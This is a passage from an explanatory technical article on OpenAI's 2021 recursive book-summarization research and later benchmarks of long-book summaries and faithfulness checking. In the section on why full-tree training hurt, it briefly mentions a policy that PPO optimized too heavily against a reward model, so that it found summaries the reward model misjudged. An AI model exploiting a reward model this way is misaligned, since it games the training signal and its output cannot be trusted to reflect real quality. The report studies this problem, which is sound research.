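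The three choices overlap somewhat, because a labeler who prefers A to B and B to C will almost certainly prefer A to C. Three independent choices have eight possible outcomes, but three summaries can be ranked in only six ways. The labeler therefore provides at most log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits of information instead of 3, which is a small loss given the large saving in time.

Wu and colleagues then trained 6-billion-parameter models on leaf tasks with different mixtures of data. The hours in the table are estimates based on average times of 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

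| Training data | Labeler time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | About equal to the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | About equal to the previous row |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | Clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | Clearly better than the previous row |

With little data, a comparison helped about as much as a demonstration and took less than a third of the time. After 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, further demonstrations helped little, while comparisons helped much more. This is striking because a written summary specifies every word, while a comparison provides at most one bit of information.

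A likely reason is that a supervised model soon learns what its labelers' summaries look like, including their mistakes, but comparisons can still teach it which of its own summaries are better. The experiment covered only short passages, one round of reinforcement learning and the smaller model, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs. The result may not hold for composition tasks.

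### How good the book summaries were

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two labelers read each book and wrote their own summaries. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a seven-point scale.

On average, the models' summaries were much worse than people's. But over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. Each policy wrote three summaries per book, so 5% is only about six. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the 175-billion-parameter model's summaries and helped the 6-billion-parameter model less.

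The labelers, who had read the books, agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better, compared with 73% in the 2020 evaluation. Many of the choices were probably easier than in 2020, because the book summaries came from models of two very different sizes, trained in several ways.

One of the summaries that scored 6 covers *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash. The summary follows his recovery, his decision to give away the money he receives, and his visit to the crash site. It leaves out nearly all the other passengers, although the novel keeps returning to the flight. It also has a man named Mark write to tell Edward about a bequest, but in the human-written summary, Mark died in the crash and his brother gave Edward the money. A summary from the supervised 175-billion-parameter model scored 1. It consists mostly of one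 sentence about the boy's fame, repeated until the summary runs out of space.

Labelers complained most often that the policy confused characters and credited their actions to the wrong people. It also missed the point of some books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that Obama had been president. Many summaries read like lists of events. All six nonfiction books were among the 11 whose summaries had the highest average ratings, ahead of most of the novels.

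#### Answering questions from a summary

The book project included a test that doesn't depend on whether people like a summary, which the 2019 and 2020 papers did not. Wu and colleagues gave the summaries to a separate question-answering model, which used them to answer questions about the original books and film scripts. Its answers were competitive with those of some earlier systems that worked from the full text, though a specialized system did considerably better.

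The authors also checked 100 questions by hand. The final summaries contained the correct answer to 10 and a partial answer, or enough to infer one, for another 12. When the authors included the question in the instructions at every level of the tree, the policy kept more of the relevant details. The first figure rose to 29 and the second fell to 8. The policy had therefore dropped many facts on the way up the tree because nothing marked them as important. Some of the failures came from the dataset, since a substantial share of its questions seemed to be about a different book.

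A test of this kind can also measure what a model learned in training rather than what it gets from a summary. GPT-3 matched or beat the best published results on most measures without being given a summary, because it had already learned about many of the works.

### Errors that moved up the tree

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The policy was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

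That mistake comes from missing context at a leaf, and the labeling rules made such mistakes hard to correct later. In a composition task, labelers judged a summary only against the policy's input, which consisted of lower-level summaries. Once a leaf summary contained a marriage proposal, a height-1 summary that repeated it counted as accurate, while one that correctly mentioned a dance would have looked wrong.

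Errors of this kind add up. A statement in the final summary of a typical book has passed through four summaries. If each step independently had a 95% chance of keeping it correct, it would have an 81% chance of still being correct after all four. In the project's results, whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries for any individual kind of task, so labelers judging the separate tasks had a more favorable impression of the summaries than readers of the whole book did.

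One of the worst examples is a summary of *In an Instant* that scored 2. The book is narrated by Finn, a girl who dies in a car crash and watches over her family and her friend Mo as a ghost. In the summary, the crash kills Mo, but two paragraphs later she is at a wedding, sending someone over to dance with her mother. The first-person narration probably caused the error. When a passage doesn't name Finn, the policy has to guess who "I" is, and its guesses can differ between leaves.

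Wu and colleagues wanted labelers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something seemed wrong. They gave this up because the models couldn't take in enough text, and because it would have complicated the software and made labeling harder.

Even with that change, the policy has no basis for keeping a detail in a mystery that may matter only because of what happens 200 pages later. Resentment between two characters can also build through moments that are each too small for a summary. A program that divides every book in the same way can't allow for these cases. The researchers suggest that a model might learn to divide up the task itself, for example by requesting the information it needs, but they did not try this.

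In the early stage of the project, labelers also had more context than the policy. They usually worked through a book's first passages in order, so they remembered text that the policy received only as summaries, and could reject mistakes the policy had no way to avoid. For a while, the reward model's inputs also differed from the labelers'. Labelers compared two summaries that followed the same earlier summaries, but the reward model received a different set of earlier summaries for each. The researchers list this mismatch among their mistakes.

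### Why each round began from a supervised model

Wu and colleagues went back to the supervised model for each new round of reinforcement learning. They considered continuing from the latest policy and measuring the KL penalty from it, but rejected this because reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of the output in unhelpful ways. At one point the policy strongly favored summaries that began "[X] reflects", with a character's name in place of X.

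An opening like that does little harm in one summary, and labelers may have liked it, since the guidelines encouraged writers to describe themes as well as events. But a policy that had learned this opening would produce few others in the next round, and a penalty for moving away from that policy would also discourage change. The researchers therefore started every round from the most recent supervised model. They based this choice on experience and did not report a controlled test, though later simulations by Wolf and colleagues also supported restarting.

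They also tried training the previous reward model further on only the newest labels. This used less computing power, but they could not tell whether it made the reward model better or worse.

### Why more training on the full tree made the model worse

A 175-billion-parameter policy trained only on first subtrees did about as well on whole books as one trained on full trees. The researchers had expected labels from every level of the tree to help, because the first subtree covers only the opening of each book, which is 11 of the 224 tasks in the worked example. Training on the opening seems to have been enough because the tasks look so similar.

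The researchers then trained one more model of this size on additional full-tree data, and it was noticeably worse than the previous one. Before they ran the final evaluation, they had seen this in the ratings for individual tasks and decided to rely on the earlier model.

They considered several explanations:

- **Too little tuning.** Runs at this size were expensive, so they had not tested many training settings.
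- **Noisy labels.** Labelers agreed less often when the input summaries were incoherent. Moving to higher levels before the lower summaries were good enough would therefore have weakened the training signal.
- **The wrong mix of tasks.** Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree training were leaves, while leaves make up nearly 90% of a real tree. A policy could get better at composition and worse at the leaves on which everything else depends.

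The last explanation fits the best full-tree model, which lost some quality at low heights as it improved at higher ones. It fits the final model poorly, because that model's ratings were lower at every height. The other two explanations could explain why full-tree training helped so little, but not why additional training did harm.

The supervised model and the reward model had not become noticeably worse on lower-level tasks by the usual measures, which suggests the problem came from the reinforcement learning. The researchers could not rule out a bug, an unlucky run, or a reward model that did well on its test comparisons but misjudged the summaries PPO found, as had happened in OpenAI's 2020 work when a policy was optimized too heavily against the reward model.

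Stale inputs are another possibility. For full-tree training, the researchers built the trees in advance with an earlier model, so the policy was often trained on input summaries unlike those it would later write. They asked whether it would help to build the trees during training, or to retrain the reward model online, as Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019. By 2021, OpenAI still had not compared online and batched labels in a controlled test.

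### Judging book summaries after 2021

Later researchers mostly kept the tree but dropped the special training. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 written instructions to summarize passages and merge the summaries. They used 100 recently published books to avoid ones GPT-4 might have memorized. They compared merging with updating a single summary while going through the book in order.

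Four annotators read the summaries without the books and marked anything confusing, such as a character who appears without explanation. When they checked their colleagues' marks, they agreed with 79.7% of them. They found no problems in 89% of the sentences in merged summaries, compared with 82% in updated ones. Yet they preferred the merged summaries overall by only 54% to 44%, because the updated summaries usually had more detail. The annotators differed in how they weighed detail against clarity, much as the 2020 labelers had disagreed about coverage and accuracy.

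This method is cheap because nobody has to read the book, but that also means it can't detect a false claim that is clear and well organized. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by hiring people who had already read a new novel for pleasure. These readers checked 3,158 statements from summaries of 26 books, for about $40 per summary.

| Model | Longest passage per task (tokens) | Statements that readers judged faithful |
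|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% |

Claude 3 Opus could read most of these books in one piece, which avoids merging errors. But longer passages can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 Turbo did no better with 100,000 tokens than GPT-4 did with 2,048. Even the best model's summaries averaged about two statements that readers did not judge fully faithful. Readers also found that all the models left out important events and the strongest ones gave too much space to the end of the book, whereas OpenAI's 2021 policy had tended to favor the beginning.

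Refuting half of the false statements required indirect reasoning. One summary described a father pressuring his son to join the family business, when he was actually paying bribes to get his son his dream job. Kim and colleagues tested whether a model could check the statements. The best method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one statement at a time. It scored 58% on F1, which combines the share of false statements a checker catches with the share of statements it flags that are actually false. A checker with 58% on both would get the same score.

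People are more consistent when they judge smaller pieces. *LongEval* (2023) found that, for long summaries of stories and medical papers, judging units such as single clauses cut the standard deviation between annotators' faithfulness scores from 18.5 to 6.8. Judging only half of the units gave nearly the same ranking, so the method can take less work.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) returned to an option that Wu and colleagues gave up, using the original text at the upper levels of the tree. It added passages from the source at each merging step, which gave better results on recent novels and court documents than merging summaries alone. The most reliable version kept the summaries and added important sentences from the source as evidence. The evaluation was automatic, and some scores compare a summary directly with the source,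 which may favor methods that supply source passages.

#### Where models stood in 2025 and 2026

Many models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need a tree, but they may not use all of the text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize 25 classics, once with the full text and once from memory. The full text usually led to a more complete summary, but for *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few others, the summary from memory was sometimes judged more complete. The same two models judged the summaries, and they compared completeness without checking accuracy. Even so, the result shows that famous books make a poor test, because models can summarize them from memory.

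*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators ranked human-written summaries above those of five leading models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 66% and 90% of the time. The human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more coherent, the quality that the 2021 book summaries had most obviously lacked. These figures combine five kinds of material, and only one of them, Chinese web novels, consists of books, so the gap for novels alone could be larger or smaller.

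Automatic checking has improved but still misses a lot. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect false statements in summaries of long stretches of novels. The score averages the share of accurate summaries a model accepts and the share of inaccurate ones it catches, so guessing scores 0.50. On texts of about 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.83, GPT-5.2-chat 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.67. With only 100 summaries at that length, each score could be off by nearly 0.1.

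Training on labeled examples raised Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.48 to 0.76 at 100,000 tokens, even though the training texts were only about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens long.
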